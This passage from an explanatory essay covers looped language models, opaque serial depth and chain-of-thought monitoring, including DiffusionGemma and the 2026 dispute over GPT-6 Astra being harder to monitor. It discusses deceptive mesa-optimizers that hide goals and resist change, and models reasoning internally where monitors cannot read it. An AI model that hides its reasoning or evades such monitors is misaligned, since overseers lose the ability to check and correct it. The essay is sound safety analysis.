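The looped language models studied so far mostly seem to refine guesses and show little sign of planning. But refinement and planning can look alike. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent also improved its plans gradually while it waited, at all three layers. A hidden state that changes less and less could be converging on either a plan or a word.

Shallow parallel methods may also remain the better choice even when more loops are available. *ALTA* provides some evidence that training tends to produce them, and the doubling method for graph connectivity shows how much they can achieve. Looping matters most for problems that have no such shortcut. Whether most of the tasks people give to language models have one is an open empirical question.

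Another reason for doubt is that more depth appears to improve predictions only slightly. The difference of 0.02 bits per byte between three loops and eight suggests that training on ordinary text does little to encourage long procedures. But an average can hide large gains on a few important tokens. In the example where 1% of tokens need a search, the search removes 60% of the loss on those tokens but lowers the average loss by only 0.003. Wu and colleagues found some sign of such differences between tokens. When they kept the same loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, predictions became 0.008 bits per byte worse.

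Even a useful search procedure may be hard to learn through training. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, each of which has to help more or less immediately. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, generating options is of little use to a network that can't yet evaluate them. Saparov and colleagues had difficulty with larger graphs, which fits this concern, although their networks were small and had no loops. Staged training, which helped Kohli and colleagues' looped models follow longer chains, might make search easier to learn.

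Reinforcement learning on long tasks seems more likely to reward planning, since a bad early decision can ruin everything that follows. It did reward planning in Sokoban. Its results in looped language models have been mixed, and they don't show whether any model learned to compare plans.

Carlsmith also warns that differences as small as 0.1% of a model's computation could be lost in the noise of training. This weakens the argument, because training may not remove planning that uses only slightly more computation, and slightly reducing the computation planning needs may not be enough to produce it.

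### A planner could still have the right goal

Planning becomes dangerous when a network plans towards something its developers didn't intend, and the extra depth from looping doesn't determine the network's goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to aim for doors or for red objects, and training wouldn't distinguish between them. Either agent could plan well, and adding loops would make it better at reaching whichever target it had learned.

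Penalizing computation could even make a network that does plan more likely to pursue the wrong goal. Evolution selected for having children, but a person avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without working out how an injury might affect their chances of having them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a time penalty would push a mesa-optimizer towards stand-ins like pain, since pursuing them takes less reasoning than working out what serves the intended objective. They therefore call such a penalty a double-edged sword. By the same reasoning, looping could make planners more common but put each one under less pressure to adopt a crude stand-in for the intended goal. Nobody has measured either effect in a looped language model.

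Researchers also disagree about how well a time penalty would prevent deception. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned penalty could largely prevent one form of it, in which training favours a planner with the simplest possible goal and the planner hides that goal to survive. It separately considers a network that acquires a bad goal early in training and then resists changes to it. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy time penalty can't rule out deception, because a fast network might contain its own learning process, which could produce a deceptive model. If that is right, the safeguard that efficient loops remove was already unreliable.

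## How much reasoning could these models do without writing it down?

Looping lets a model do more computation where nobody can read it. A standard transformer can send results from its last layers back to its first only by writing tokens, so a 60-layer model that needs 600 layers' worth of dependent steps has to write at least nine tokens along the way. Those tokens may explain the reasoning badly, but the reasoning has to pass through them, which makes the chain of thought a good place for people or other models to look for signs of misbehaviour.

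### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this argument with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. They measure it as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, where each operation combines two numbers or applies a function to a single one. They use circuits instead of counting layers because it isn't obvious what a layer is. A step that only rescales a vector, for example, might count as one layer or as none. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, because otherwise a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make any model look shallow.

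The analyst then marks the readable points, which for a language model are normally its input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation from some readable points to the next one.

A toy network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies the function, which takes 4 more. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them in two rounds, which takes another 3, so the depth is at most 9.

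Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these by hand:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds, though its bounds for these models are about 28% higher. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts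 designs are probably shallower, although this one also had only 28 layers.

### Ways around the text

The differences between designs are easier to see if we count layers rather than elementary operations. The table assumes a model with 60 layers and, where length matters, 1,000 written tokens.

| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 |
| The same 60 layers, looped twice | 120 |
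| Recurrent layers that each pass a state to the next token | About 1,060 |
| 100 continuous thoughts in a row | 6,000 |
| Final hidden state passed to the next token along with the text | 60,000 |
| Hidden vectors kept in a memory that lasts between queries | No fixed limit |

A standard 60-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also applies 60,000 layers in sequence, but its reasoning has to pass through a token after every 60. A model that hands its final hidden state to the next token writes the same readable text, but its reasoning can pass through the hidden state instead. The text therefore no longer limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

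In ordinary recurrent layers, information can move up a layer or along to the next token, but not down to a lower layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate depth by adding the number of layers to the number of tokens instead of multiplying them. Even this estimate can be far too high. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form that is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

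Some of the tricks that make looping more efficient could increase how much a model can reason without writing it down. For example, if all the loops share one key-value cache to save memory, a token's first loop can read what the previous token's last loop stored. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the model that loops 60 layers twice, each new token could lengthen the chain of computation by another 60 layers, so sharing the cache could affect the readability of the model's reasoning far more than adding the second loop did.

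### DiffusionGemma, 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep

All these figures depend on which points count as readable, and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much. This text diffusion model, adapted from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, starts from a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

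Nobody can read such a vector directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the bound with and without assuming that the information passed between revisions is interpretable.

| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

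The last row assumes DiffusionGemma runs all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

To find out which assumption is right, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each position's vector and flattened the rest. Scores on programming, maths and science tests didn't fall, so a few tokens hold what the model needs from each vector. They then examined those tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even after only the first revision, more than 85% matched or resembled the token that ended up at that position or nearby. The vectors seem to carry mostly guesses about the final text.

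When Engels and colleagues kept the eight most likely tokens instead, scores held up again, but many of those tokens had no visible connection to the final text, especially in late revisions. They are probably noise, though the researchers can't rule out that some carry reasoning.

They also had another model read both systems' outputs and answer questions about how each had reached its answer. It did about equally well for both systems. This may be partly because the answers were long enough to fill many canvases, and only text passes from one canvas to the next.

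A reader who can see every intermediate state may still be unable to follow the reasoning. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It sometimes wrote the number first, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished answer didn't show that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture whether a reader can follow the reasoning. A written chain of thought often sets out its steps in order because models learn from people who write that way, but the steps may not appear in order when a model can revise all of its text at once.

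### Deciding before training what counts as readable

Engels and colleagues could justify the lower figure only by experimenting on a finished model, and they warn that a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning might have changed the answer. Sheffield and colleagues want a figure that a company can calculate before training a model, so they base their rule on where the model's outputs come from.

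A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets four conditions. Pretraining must first have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The model must still choose from the same set of outputs, which excludes continuous thoughts, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens. It must not have been altered to treat those outputs as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of another network's hidden states. Finally, training must not backpropagate through the point, because small adjustments that make an output more useful to the next layer would pull it away from any meaning a person could recognise.

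By this rule, an agent that reasons in text has the depth of a single forward pass, however long it works, even if it summarises its own notes or exchanges written messages with other agents. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. DiffusionGemma counts as deep because its vectors never had a human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often decode the vectors today, but expect this to get harder as models grow.

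One objection is that reinforcement learning can turn written reasoning into something close to gibberish, and the rule would still count it as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are stricter in principle, since they think the case for trusting the text weakens as training rewards it more for solving problems and less for resembling human writing. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible. But under that requirement, a company couldn't know its model's depth until training had finished, and it would have a reason to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make the text a less accurate record.

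They weighed several other rules:

- **Rewording:** A model's behaviour would have to stay the same when another program rephrases its reasoning. This too can be checked only after training, and rewording already lowers the performance of some current models.
- **A narrow channel:** Only a few tokens could pass at each step. This would exclude diffusion models that work purely in tokens, which the proposed rule accepts despite doubts about how legible they will be. Used alone, it would let invented tokens through.
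- **Direct tests:** Researchers could measure what a model can do without writing. This comes closest to what people care about, but the results depend on how the testers prompt or fine-tune the model.

The measure also makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look unusually deep, because that model runs a long series of operations that each involve very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. The measure misses anything a shallow model learns by training on a deep model's outputs, so they ask companies to disclose such training.

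### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

The measure was theoretical until 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* made it a subject of public dispute. According to Gizmodo, the article's anonymous source said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, though only to a "limited" degree.

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (reported by Hashim). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an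 industry standard with proper technical specifications.

Many of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously (it-daily, *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. TNW (2026) points out that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood, where Greenblatt worked, had signed the same 2025 position paper, which called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

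OpenAI released Astra the next day and reported that its reasoning was indeed harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote similar amounts, but Astra was still harder to monitor on two of the tests. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

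The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra more directly, giving it competition maths problems and allowing no written reasoning. Astra could solve half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI revised the system card several times in September, but its change log has no entries about architecture. Sheffield and colleagues, including Greenblatt, say the cause of the drop is unclear.

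### Is looping to blame?

Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks Astra probably uses loops but that they aren't what made its reasoning harder to monitor. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and few people would conclude that Sol is much less interpretable. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak likewise attributed the drop to more capable models, not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo.

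The comparison with Luna shows that a model can write less without looping, but it doesn't show why the reasoning is shorter. A model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes along the way, or because it does the same steps internally, where readers can't see them. The institute's maths result suggests that at least some of the steps are being done internally. In his conclusion, Raschka himself mentions access to more internal computation as one reason for shorter reasoning, which is close to what the critics fear.

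There is little evidence from other models. Raschka notes that a 1-billion-parameter full-bandwidth transformer, which carries a hidden state from token to token, wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over what its written reasoning contains. That statement doesn't cover the growth in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the two changes went together.

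### What a factor of two allows

If Pachocki's figure covers every path from one written token to the next, it rules out the designs at the bottom of the earlier table but still allows modest looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have 200 separate layers, 100 layers run twice, or 50 run four times. It could also loop only its middle layers, as GLM-5.4 does to add 36% to its depth.

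But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can convert the ratio into an absolute number. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs compare them with a public model instead. Pachocki also didn't say whether the figure is a maximum or an average, or whether it would include a hidden state or shared cache that connects one token to the next. The reports about Astra mention only recurrent depth, so there is no particular reason to suspect such a connection, but his statement doesn't rule it out.

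GPT-4 may also be the wrong baseline for judging how much depth changed. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Sol had 80, an Astra with an effective depth of 240 would be within Pachocki's limit and still three times as deep as Sol. Open models have deepened so slowly that even a doubling of depth would equal years of their ordinary growth.

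The effect of doubling a model's depth depends on the problem. With the doubling method, ten layers are enough to follow a chain of 256 pointers, and twenty are enough for 262,144. For repeated squaring, where no such shortcut is known, twice the layers allows only about twice the steps. So a threefold increase in depth could explain all of the nearly ninefold increase in the length of maths problems that Astra solves without writing out its reasoning, or very little of it. Better training can also teach a model to use depth it already had, and Engels and colleagues note that standard models have been getting better at reasoning without text as they grow.

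Whatever Astra's depth is, a developer with a working looped model can try more loops in the next one without adding weights. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.
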